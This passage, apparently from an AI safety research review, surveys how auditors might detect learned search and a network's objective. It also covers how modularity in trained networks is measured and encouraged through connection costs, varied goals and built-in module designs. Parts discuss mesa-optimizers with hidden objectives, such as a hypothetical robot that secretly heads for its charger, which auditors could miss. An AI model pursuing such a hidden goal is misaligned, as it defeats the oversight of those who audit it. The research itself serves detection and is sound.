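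Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward. Theirs is the strongest such claim among these cases, because the network has rival plans and a way to choose between them. However, Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, and part of this network's objective exists only as a side effect of how the paths grow. Whether the network qualifies depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. For safety, the answer may matter less than the fact that an engineer who read only the target channels would miss the preference that decides between two routes.

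### What an auditor would have to find

An auditor should call a circuit a search only if she finds at least two candidates inside the network before it produces an output. She should then show that the candidates' consequences affect which one the network chooses. In Sokoban, for example, she could block the far end of a route and check that the plan changes at the near end. If she suppresses the chosen candidate, the network should switch to the next best one and act on it. Finally, the same mechanism should work on problems unlike those in training, because a network that had memorised answers could pass the other tests on familiar problems.

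By this standard, the recurrent Sokoban network is the clearest case of search. There is good evidence that Leela looks ahead and some evidence that it considers alternatives. The language models plan words in advance, but no one has shown that they compare alternatives.

Identifying the objective requires another test that separates goals that coincide in training. In the warehouse robot, the auditor might find a value that marks the end of every planned route. She would then have to give the route module a list of positions in which the bay and the charger are far apart, and see which one the value marks.

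An auditor can also miss a search completely. Bush and colleagues tested whether their Sokoban agent stores its plan as a sequence of actions, such as left, left, up. Probes for the action at each future step did only a little better than probes that read the board. The agent was planning, but it stored its plan square by square. Similarly, Ma and Rui saw no measurable effect when they patched the heads of Gemma-3-27B one at a time at the line break, and found the mechanism only when they patched five together. So a method that has found search in one network may miss it in another that stores its plans differently.

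Nobody designed these networks to be readable, so they don't show what a search circuit looks like in a network designed that way. People can follow the circuits in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, but none of those transformers' tasks needed search. A good next experiment would be to train a sparse or modular network on Sokoban until it plays about as well as the DRC network, and then repeat the same tests on it.

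The existing cases give one reason to expect that structure can make search easier to find. Leela has a token for every square of the chessboard, and the DRC network stores its activations in the same layout as the Sokoban grid. Researchers knew where to look for a plan in both networks because the layout matched the board. Bush and colleagues warn that such a match is unlikely to exist in every agent, and a language model doesn't have one. The matching layout also didn't prevent either network from planning.

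## Do ordinary trained networks contain modules, and how is that measured?

A language model has no chessboard layout to guide an auditor, but if training has sorted the model's parts into modules, she could examine them one at a time. Researchers have looked for modules in many networks that weren't designed to be modular, and their results don't always agree. Some measure structural modularity from the wiring alone, while others test for functional modularity by damaging part of a network and seeing which abilities suffer.

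### Scoring the wiring

Wiring measures treat the network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each neuron is a point, and each weight is a line whose strength is the weight's absolute value.

One common measure is the modularity score Q. It takes a proposed division into modules and compares the share of lines that fall inside modules with the share expected if the lines joined points at random. When all lines are equally strong, the formula is:

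$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here m is the number of lines in the graph, L_c is the number of lines with both ends in module c, and d_c is the number of line ends attached to points in c.

Two triangles joined by a single line form a graph with 7 lines and therefore 14 line ends. If each triangle is a module, each module contains 3 lines and 7 ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Moving one of the joined corners into the other triangle's module lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six points in one module gives exactly 0. A network's score is the highest Q that software can find among the possible divisions.

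Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a different measure, the normalised cut or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

For each of the k clusters, W is the total strength of the lines that leave the cluster, and vol is the total strength of all the line ends attached to its neurons. A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. In the example, one of each triangle's 7 line ends belongs to the line that leaves the triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of clusters, which gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leaves the cluster. For the triangles, this is 1/7, or about 14%.

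Trying every division of a thousand neurons would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues approximated the best one with spectral clustering. The algorithm builds a matrix from the connection strengths and calculates its first k eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. In the example, the first eigenvector gives every point the same number, but the second gives the corners of one triangle 1, 1 and 0.59 and those of the other −1, −1 and −0.59, with the values closer to zero at the joined corners. The algorithm then groups neurons whose numbers are similar across all k eigenvectors. Filan and colleagues usually divided networks into 12 clusters.

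### Why a score needs a baseline

A network with a few strong weights and many weak ones will have some clusters by accident. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, usually 50 times, and measured the n-cut of every shuffled copy.

Comparing networks with shuffled copies of themselves can reverse a conclusion about their modularity. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits, had an average n-cut of 10.02. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights lowered the average to 9.06, and a lower n-cut indicates more modularity. But shuffled copies of the penalised networks averaged 6.50, so the penalised networks were much less modular than chance would produce.

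Two other training methods, pruning and dropout, did help. Pruning deletes weak weights, here until 90% of all weights were gone, and dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The table converts some of the average n-cuts into the share of connection strength that leaves a cluster. VGG is a larger image-recognition design, trained here on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

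| Network | Extra methods | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | none | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | pruning | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | dropout, pruning | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | dropout, pruning | 86% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout | 74% | 69% | 0 of 5 |
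| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout, pruning | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks with dropout and pruning were about 23 standard deviations more clusterable than their shuffled copies, which is too large a gap to be chance, but 70% of the connection strength still left the average cluster. Large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection were also more clusterable than nearly all their shuffled copies, though sometimes only slightly. In ResNet-50, for example, 34.4% of the connection strength left the average cluster, compared with 34.9% after shuffling. When Filan and colleagues divided networks into two clusters instead of 12, none of their 40 pruned, fully connected networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies. These networks are modular, but only weakly, and their divisions are much less clean than the warehouse robot's.

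The clustering seems to come from learning. Networks trained on more random images than they could memorise were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. With a smaller random set and no dropout, all ten networks memorised the images and were more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

The scale of the weights can also distort the score. Many neurons pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. But in the graph, the neuron now has stronger lines to the layer before it and weaker lines to the layer after, so it looks more separate from the later layer. Shuffled copies share this distortion only if the whole layer changes scale. When Filan and colleagues added a training penalty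 to encourage clusters, they had to reset every neuron's scale after each step, because otherwise training could have improved the score by rescaling alone.

Transformers need a different graph because their components communicate through the residual stream. Wang measures how closely the directions one component writes to match the directions another reads from, and divides by the overall size of both so that rescaling has no effect. Grouping GPT-2's attention heads by this measure put all five induction heads in one community. Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and ablating the community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to do this. But the same community contains two of the three heads that supply the name in a different, well-studied task, so strongly connected heads don't necessarily do a single job.

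### Removing one cluster at a time

Filan and colleagues tested the link between wiring and function indirectly, using pictures of two digits side by side. In one version the two digits always matched. In the other they were independent and the network had to add them, so it would benefit from processing each half separately. The pruned networks beat their shuffled versions by a wider margin on the addition task (8.46 against 9.18) than on the matching digits (8.92 against 9.04). Filan and colleagues also expected this effect with a mixture of two unrelated sets of images, but didn't find it.

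*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested the function of clusters directly by removing the neurons a cluster had in one layer. It compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random groups of the same size from that layer. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, clusters based on the whole network's weights did roughly 40 to 50% more damage than random groups. For ResNet-18 they did slightly less damage than random groups on average, and for the CIFAR-10 version of VGG they did only about half as much. Even in those two networks, more clusters than expected ranked among the most damaging, so the method finds some important groups, although the typical cluster there isn't important.

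Removing a cluster tended to affect the different image classes more evenly than removing a random group of neurons did, so the clusters weren't devoted to particular classes either. But in several networks, a single artificial image could excite a cluster's neurons together more strongly than a random group's, so the neurons in a cluster apparently respond to related visual features. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to choose which groups to study, because it can't identify what a group does.

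### Masks that isolate a sub-task

The weights can be specialised even when the neurons are not. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that computation happens in the weights, and that neurons are like wires that several computations may use. They therefore looked for the weights that each sub-task needs.

Csordás and colleagues first train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights. They then give each weight an adjustable probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9. A second round of training adjusts only these probabilities, using examples of one sub-task and a penalty for every weight kept. The result is a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Because the mask is learned, it might pick out a circuit that the full network does not rely on. To guard against this, they also test the inverted mask, which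 deletes the weights the sub-task seemed to need.

They separate two properties that people often expect of modules: specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights each time the same function is needed. When networks learned both to add and to multiply, the hidden layers shared fewer weights between the two operations than the input and output layers did, which indicates some specialisation.

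Csordás and colleagues found that networks did not reuse a learned operation even in a very simple task, calculating a + b and c + d with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The fully connected network received the sums one at a time, so it could have used one adder for both, but it learned a separate adder for each. The weights kept by the mask for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1%, or chance, on the other. Deleting those weights reduced accuracy on the first sum to 20% and left accuracy on the second at 94%. The sums were even more separate in a recurrent network, where the corresponding figures were 2% and 100%. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to route both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, and the weights that route information also transform it.

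They found similar duplication in a language task, where networks learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The same rules governed every combination of commands, but masks trained on some combinations removed weights needed for others. In networks that classified CIFAR-10 images, the masks revealed weights that mattered for only one class. Without the airplane weights, the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships. Hod and colleagues found no such class-specific groups among neurons, so an auditor's conclusion may depend on whether she groups neurons or weights.

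*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) also tests individual weights, training an ordinary fully connected network on five related binary-sequence tasks and then silencing the weights one at a time to see which task each affects. Each task had its own set of selective weights, and the pattern recurred in independently trained networks.

### Modules that no neuron belongs to

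Suppose two neurons store p + q and p − q, and one task needs only p while another needs only q. Deleting either neuron harms both tasks, so neither seems specialised. But adding the two activations gives 2p, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2q. Removing the sum from the network's activity would harm only the first task. The modules here are directions in the activations rather than groups of neurons.

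Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They tested for a double dissociation between two tasks with nothing in common, meaning that removing one part of the network harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. When they removed groups of neurons, a score for this effect was 0.59 in networks with one type of neuron and 0.00 in networks with another type. The second score rose to 0.37 when an algorithm rotated the activations before choosing what to remove, and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear transformation.

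A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that the network doesn't use, which is why the ablation matters. Saha and colleagues did no ablations on language models. They showed that one set of directions is better for finding sentences with the same grammar and another for finding sentences with the same meaning, but a model could store the two kinds of information in separate directions and still process them together. Researchers also need to know in advance which two functions they want the method to separate.

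### Specialised neurons in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from large models. The researchers gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each question was paired with a nearly identical one that had a different answer. For every neuron, they estimated how much the change in its activation between the two versions contributed to the change in the answer, then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

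Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When the researchers replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative question, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective, with accuracy falling by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else, which makes it less likely that the groups merely reflect the vocabulary of the questions.

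This is good evidence of functional specialisation, but the groups are not compartments. Neurons for all four domains sit mostly in the same middle and late layers, and even two tasks in one domain have mostly different top neurons. The method also misses any neuron that behaves identically on both versions of a question, however essential it is, so some general-purpose neurons could go undetected. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) gives reason to take that possibility seriously, since it reports a small set of neurons that remain highly active across different tasks.

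The number of modules found in a model depends partly on how many the researchers ask for. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into groups and uses language models to label each group from the text that activates it. With ten groups, one covers algorithmic programming. With twenty, that group splits into several narrower ones, including code analysis and debugging. Locations can also differ between models. Earlier work found neurons selective for one human language at both ends of a network, but *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) finds them mainly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions.

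### Where a search could sit

A division of the network with a high Q or a low n-cut is a sensible starting point for an auditor, but it doesn't confine a search to one part. In the digit networks, most of a typical cluster's connection strength leads out of it, so a search could easily run across several clusters. Leela's look-ahead spans many layers, so an auditor who examined one layer or cluster at a time might see only fragments of it. The scores also average over the whole network, so a small search circuit would hardly change them. Low modularity doesn't rule out a distinct search either, since a search could occupy its own directions in the activations without having any neurons to itself.

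Functional tests could better locate search in a network, but only with a task that isolates it. For example, a researcher could train one mask on Sokoban levels where the obvious route works and another on levels where it is blocked. Weights needed only for the blocked levels would be good candidates for the search. The researcher would then have to delete those weights and test the agent on other kinds of blocked level, because the network might have learned a separate planner for them, just as networks can learn two adders.

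Even a perfect result on these measures would not show what a network's objective is. The warehouse robot would score very well on all of them whether its route module searched for the loading bay or the charger.

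## What makes a network become modular?

Ordinary training leaves most networks only weakly modular, so engineers who want clear modules have to encourage them deliberately. The main ideas for doing this come from evolutionary biology. Living things are full of modules, from organs to groups of proteins, but early computer simulations of evolution mostly produced non-modular networks, and researchers wanted to know what the simulations lacked. One hypothesis is that goals in nature keep changing while their sub-goals stay the same. Another is that connections take resources to build and run. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists further candidates, such as the benefit of preventing different patterns of activity from interfering with each other.

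These simulations evolve networks instead of training them with gradient descent. The software starts with a population of random networks, scores each one on a task, and copies the better ones with small random changes, or mutations. It repeats this for many generations.

### Changing goals with shared parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested the first hypothesis on logic circuits and on very small neural networks. The neural networks received images from an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high. Each half of the retina had its own set of patterns that counted as an object. One goal was to report whether there were objects in both halves, and the other was to report whether there was an object in at least one half. Both goals require the network to detect objects in each half, and they differ only in how it combines the two results.

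Evolution produced non-modular designs when the goal was fixed. Kashtan and Alon then switched between the goals at short, regular intervals, every 20 generations for the logic circuits. They reported that the neural networks developed one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change when the goal changed. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), goals that varied at random, without shared sub-goals, did not produce modularity.

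The usual explanation is that a modular network has less to change when the goal switches. If the final part contains a tenth of the weights, evolution can keep the other nine tenths unchanged. In a non-modular network, a change that helps with the new goal is likely to damage something else. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* also describes a mathematical model in which modularity declines once the goals stop varying. If trained networks behave the same way, finishing training on one fixed goal could undo the modularity gained earlier.

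The effect seems to be fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. A project that began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, introduced by CallumMcDougall (2022) in *Selection Theorems*, also failed to replicate it. The team evolved neural networks on the retina task, and the networks came out tangled rather than modular with both fixed and alternating goals. Changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference.

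The team used a simpler way of choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon had, and had not yet tried the logic circuits, so this was not an exact replication. But the team pointed out that such details shouldn't matter much if alternating goals explain much of the modularity in nature.

The team suspected that repeating the same switch was the problem. Evolution could select a tangled network that happened to need only a small change to get from "and" to "or". Modules should help more when the changes are new. The team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same sub-goals, so that no goal came up twice. They also admitted that their set-up might be unable to find modular networks.

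The kind of mutation may matter too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* studies modular goals, in which particular groups of inputs affect particular groups of outputs. Modules evolved when mutations multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. Multiplication barely changes a strength that is close to zero, so connections that have almost disappeared tend to stay weak, while addition brings them back. Gradient descent also adds something to each weight, though not at random, so modular goals may not be enough to produce modules in networks trained this way.

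### What counts as a modular change?

Kashtan and Alon chose goals whose common parts were easy to see. For anything more complicated than a retina, engineers would need a definition. The AI Safety Camp team proposed calling a change from one goal to another modular if there are two networks, one that performs perfectly on the first goal and one on the second, whose weights differ only inside a single module.

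By this definition, changing the warehouse robot's destination is a modular change. Two robots could contain the same information about cameras, corridors and motors, and differ only in the part that stores the destination.

A reader pointed out a flaw, which the team agreed was real. Large networks often have far more weights than they need, so perhaps a tenth of them could solve either goal alone. Engineers could then switch between any two goals, however unrelated, by replacing only that tenth, and every change would count as modular. The reader suggested first discarding the weights that do nothing, but that requires defining what it means for a weight to do nothing.

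Even a sound definition would only establish that a modular solution exists. Training might still find one of the many tangled solutions instead.

### Charging for connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the second hypothesis on the same retina task but kept the goal fixed at "left and right" for 25,000 generations. Their networks had at most 23 nodes, including the eight inputs, and 129 adjustable numbers. Evolution selected for performance alone in 50 runs, and for both performance and low connection cost in another 50. They defined connection cost as the sum of the squared connection lengths, and counted it in only a quarter of selection decisions so that performance would matter more.

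The median modularity score Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. Clune and colleagues also divided each network into the two parts that gave the highest Q. This division separated the left inputs from the right ones in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it.

A separate search for good networks at every combination of cost and modularity helped explain why performance alone didn't produce modules. Networks with perfect performance turned up throughout the range, so selection for performance didn't favor modular ones. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, however, lower cost was associated with higher modularity.

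They ruled out several other explanations:

- Replacing the cost with a random number, to check whether any second objective would do, did not produce the same modularity.
- Counting connections instead of measuring them worked about as well, so the effect did not depend on length.
- Shuffling the positions of the inputs still gave a Q of 0.35, so the networks were not just copying the layout of the retina.
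- Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them produced neither sparser nor more modular networks. The selection pressure was necessary.

A penalty on connections also increased modularity, though by less, on a task with no natural halves, where the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. An auditor should therefore be careful about assuming that every module in a network developed under such a penalty corresponds to a sub-task.

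The Q scores also call for caution because part of their rise may come from having less wiring, whatever the network has learned. Clune and colleagues found that even among randomly generated networks, those with less wiring tended to be more modular. The split between left and right inputs is better evidence, because there is no reason to expect a random reduction in wiring to follow the structure of the task.

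Networks evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster. When Clune and colleagues took networks that performed perfectly and changed the goal from "and" to "or", those with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for those without. When the goal changed from "or" to "and", the medians were 12 and 222.5. Modularity may not be the only reason. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* describes networks that evolved with a connection cost while the researchers kept their modularity low. These networks were more hierarchical than networks evolved for performance alone, and they also adapted faster.

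Connection costs seem more dependable than alternating goals. With a fixed goal, they produced about as much modularity as alternating goals did at their best, and combining the two methods produced more than either alone. Another group found that connection costs also made computer chip designs modular, and *The Effect of Connection Cost on Modularity in Evolved Neural Networks* (Pollack and Lowell, 2014) returned to the question. But Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 result in which a preference for short connections made simulated networks modular as they learned. Other learning algorithms didn't reproduce that result, so success in evolved networks doesn't guarantee success with gradient descent.

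### Penalties during gradient descent

The simplest way to penalize connections in gradient descent is to add a term for the size of the weights to the training loss, but the results have been disappointing. Filan and colleagues' digit networks trained with this penalty were much less modular than their own shuffled copies. The penalty discourages strong connections regardless of which neurons they join.

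A locality penalty encourages a network to become modular. Engineers give every neuron a position in an imaginary space and penalize long connections more than short ones. This favors keeping neurons that work together close to each other, as in the brain, where wiring takes up space and energy. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced a version called brain-inspired modular training in 2023. They wanted to make drawings of networks easier to read, and tried it on tasks such as learning mathematical formulas, where the penalty made the structure of the solution visible.

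Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their penalty is:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc} \sum_{i,j} \log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

The sum covers every connection in the network. Here w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, d_s is a constant that adjusts how much distance matters compared with size, and λ_cc sets the strength of the whole penalty.

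The logarithm favors a few strong connections over many weak ones. A simpler penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, is 2 for either one weight of size 2 or two weights of size 1. Ignoring distance, the logarithmic penalty is about 1.10 for the single weight and 1.39 for the pair.

A neuron's starting position is arbitrary, so an important connection might be long just by chance. The software therefore periodically rearranges the neurons, following Liu and colleagues. It takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer, tries swapping each one with every other neuron in that layer, and keeps the swap that lowers the penalty most. The neurons keep their connections, so the network still computes the same thing.

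### Modules in small agents

Soligo and colleagues trained agents in three tiny grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach the correct key of two on a 4-by-4 grid. In the other two, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, first on a 4-by-4 grid and then in a 3-by-3-by-2 space. Each network that chose the agent's moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, with about a thousand weights between the two layers. The researchers trained the agent with the penalty, deleted the weakest connections, and then trained it further without the penalty.

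As the penalty increased, the networks separated into modules that each controlled movement along one axis. The arrangement of the neurons changed so that, for example, the inputs for left-right position lined up with the outputs for moving left and right.

Standard software for finding modules often cut these in the wrong places, because it treats a layered network like any other graph. The researchers started from the software's divisions and merged neighbouring groups whenever this improved a score. The score is higher when groups keep most of their connection strength inside and their neurons are active at the same times. The researchers wanted the structural modules to match the functional ones as closely as possible.

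They then tested what the modules did by changing the weights. In one 3D agent, setting every value in a module to −50, which in effect disables it, reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. Disabling a different module in an agent from the key world reduced up and down moves by 95%. Reversing the signs of that module's values made the agent move the wrong way, and its up and down moves went from 37 successes per failure to 103 failures per success. The separation was less clean in a key-world agent with a much weaker penalty, where disabling the two modules reduced movement along their axes by 91% and 42%.

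This is good evidence of functional modularity, and stronger than the wiring scores alone could provide. But at the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds, though by only 0.8% in the key world. Stronger penalties also made the obstacle agents rely more on goal information and less on obstacle information, which most engineers would not want.

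The structure did expose one flaw in an agent that the team also trained to play the video game Pong. The agent's sparse network depended heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. This helped in training because the opponent always followed the ball, but the agent would have played badly against an opponent with another strategy. The team removed that input and retrained the agent with little loss in performance.

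None of this shows how a locality penalty would affect learned search. The agents received the positions of the goal and the obstacles relative to themselves, so a few simple rules might be enough to play well. They could also handle movement along each axis fairly separately in these worlds. In Sokoban, by contrast, pushing a box right may only make sense as preparation for pushing it up, so a useful planner would be hard to split by axis. The agents' networks are also tiny compared with Leela's.

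Varied goals have been tested even less with gradient descent. A reader of the AI Safety Camp posts tried the team's idea on side-by-side pairs of handwritten digits. One set of networks learned to add the digits. The other set was trained on a different weighted sum of the digits every ten passes through the data, and on ordinary addition at the end. The reader then changed one digit at a time and measured how much the networks' activations moved, on the theory that half of a modular network should hardly react. The activations moved about 20% less with varied goals (0.55 compared with 0.68). This is encouraging, but it comes from about four runs with an improvised measure, and in one or two further attempts the network failed to learn at all.

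### Would varied goals also encourage search?

The varied goals that separate a network into modules might also lead one of those modules to become a planner. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues implies that search becomes more useful as a task becomes more varied. This inference combines two separate lines of work, and none of the experiments on modularity tested for search.

The strength of the inference depends on what adapts to the change. Kashtan and Alon's networks never received the current goal as an input. After each switch of goal, evolution changed the connections until the network did well again, so the adaptation happened in training and the network itself did not need to search. In the toy model, by contrast, one fixed set of weights has to handle the variety while the network runs.

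The robot's engineers could vary its destination in either way. If they retrained it each month, first on the loading bay and then on the repair desk, the route module could store one turn for each junction and learn a new table each month. If every parcel carried a label that could name any junction in the building, one set of weights would have to handle every destination, and searching a map would again take less space than a table. Most practical agents are closer to the second case, because their instructions change from one task to the next.

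The effect of the AI Safety Camp team's plan to avoid repeating goals could depend on whether the network gets information about the current goal. If it gets none, its behavior can only be a compromise between goals or change through further training. If it receives the goal as an input, or can infer it from recent rewards, it can adapt while it runs, and a general search may be a good way to do that.

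Variety could still make an agent's goal easier to see. The same team suggested varying an agent's objective while keeping the navigation skills it needs the same, in the hope that it would develop a "goal module" that people could inspect. They also considered freezing this module while the rest of the system became more capable, but highly doubted this would work. In the robot, such a module would hold the destination in one place and pass it to a planner that could accept any destination. An auditor would be much more likely to notice that the destination was the charger. But the robot would now have a general planner, which the prevention claim was supposed to rule out.

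A goal module may not form even when the goal varies. In Soligo and colleagues' key world, the correct key varied, but the modules followed the axes of movement, and both still used the input that identified the key. A goal module may have been unnecessary because the goal already arrived as a separate input.

Connection costs avoid this problem because they can produce modules while the goal stays fixed. A locality penalty on a narrow task is therefore the safer starting point for engineers who want modules without making search more useful to the network. As noted earlier, though, sparse wiring may itself favour search.

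## Do built-in modules and expert routing fix what each part learns?

Engineers can build modules in, as with the warehouse robot, instead of relying on a training penalty to produce them. This fixes how the modules are connected, but training still sets the weights inside each one, and usually only the final answer affects the training score.

### Networks with modules designed in

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known design, the neural module network, built to answer questions about pictures. Ordinary grammar software parses each question, and fixed rules turn the parse into a layout of modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module marks the red regions and another marks the circles. A "re-attend" module shifts the circle marks upwards, a "combine" module keeps the regions where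 the two sets of marks overlap, and a "measure" module checks whether anything is left. Other questions use different arrangements of modules from the same set. The version for photographs had 1,995 modules and 66,549 layouts.

Training supplies only the correct answers, with no examples of what each module should output. Andreas and colleagues expected the modules to specialise anyway, which is plausible because a module for marking dogs has to be useful in every layout that mentions dogs. But their system also includes a network that reads only the question and can guess, for example, that a bear is brown, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the modules worked as intended. For an auditor, the design's main advantage is that a conventional program chooses the sequence of modules, which rules out a learned router planning that sequence.

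*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) describes a network whose modules have no assigned roles and compete for input. Each module has its own memory and weights. At every time step, each module divides its attention between the real input and a row of zeros. The few modules that attend most to the real input read it and update their memories, while the rest keep theirs unchanged. The active modules can then read from all the others, including the inactive ones.

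An ordinary recurrent network would have to learn this kind of separation by itself. To keep k unrelated processes apart, (k − 1)/k of its connections would have to be exactly zero, or 90% for ten processes. Goyal and colleagues report that their modules learn to respond to different patterns in a sequence. However, each module has a loop and a memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make search more likely.

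*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) describes a more recent design for agents in grid worlds. A shared network reads the board, and separate output modules, called heads, answer different questions: which squares are within reach, what the shortest path is, which of two goals is better, and which move to make. When Zakershahrak trained the agent only to answer questions, its map of reachable squares matched the true map almost perfectly (an overlap of 0.99 out of 1). But its average return in play was 0.31, compared with 0.89 for an agent trained only to act.

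An accurate answer from one head therefore reveals little about how the agent chooses its moves. Replacing the specialised heads lowered the overlap by 0.18, so these heads improve accuracy, but this doesn't show that each head performs only its own task. The design also isn't meant to prevent planning, since one head has to produce shortest paths.

### Checking modules against their names

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) tested whether modules do what their names suggest. The network received two photographs and a sentence, and had to decide whether the sentence was true. For "all the dogs are black", a "find" module should mark every dog, a "filter" module should keep the black ones, and a "count" module should count each set so that the network can compare the totals. People marked the correct output of every module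 for 536 examples, and the researchers supplied the correct module layouts so that parsing mistakes would not affect the test.

The network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11 for agreement with the human markings. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposes regions of the image misses some objects. In one example, the count module correctly answered "three" even though the find module's output was meaningless for most regions.

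The count module could do this because it also received visual information about each region and had enough weights to find and filter objects itself. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with one that has no weights and only adds up the probabilities it receives, which raised agreement to 0.28. The language model that processed the sentence had also added information about "red" to its representation of "car" in "red car", so the find module could look for red cars and leave the filter module nothing to do. Agreement rose to 0.47 when they blocked that information, trained the find and filter modules on labelled examples, and used a small count module that could not see the image, though accuracy fell slightly. This is a large improvement, but still only about half of the possible maximum.

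Subramanian and colleagues studied a similar network that answers questions about written passages. To find the longest touchdown in a report of a football game, its find module should select all the touchdowns and a separate module should pick the longest. Picking the longest is a very small search, since it compares candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. When the researchers left out the modules for sorting and comparing, the network's performance fell only slightly, but the remaining modules matched their intended jobs less well. The researchers explain that the find module then has to select the longest touchdown itself, which would mean that the search moved into a module meant only to select all the touchdowns.

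Ordinary performance tests may not reveal such a change. On new kinds of sentences about photographs, the network whose modules' behavior least matched their names tended to perform best. But on one test with written passages, training the modules on their own jobs greatly improved performance on unfamiliar questions.

### Separate modules that fail to specialise

Real photographs and texts don't come with a single correct division of labour. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore invented tasks where they knew the right division exactly. In the simplest, each example contained two inputs and a label for one of several rules, and each rule was a different weighted sum of the inputs. There were between 2 and 32 rules and the same number of modules, so each module could learn one rule. The output was a weighted sum:

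$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m} p_m\,\hat{y}_m$$

Here ŷ_m is the answer from module m and p_m is the share of the output it provides.

Mittal and colleagues compared four ways to solve these tasks:

- a single network with no modules
- a modular network in which each p_m could depend on the whole input
- a modular network in which each p_m could depend only on the rule label
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule by hand

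They measured collapse, which happens when training leaves some modules with little to do. One score is 1 − R × p_min, where R is the number of modules and p_min is the average share of the least-used one. With four modules, an equal share is 25%. If the least-used module provides 5% of the output, the score is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. Choosing modules at random keeps this score at zero but produces no specialisation, so they also measured how close the modules came to a one-to-one match with the rules.

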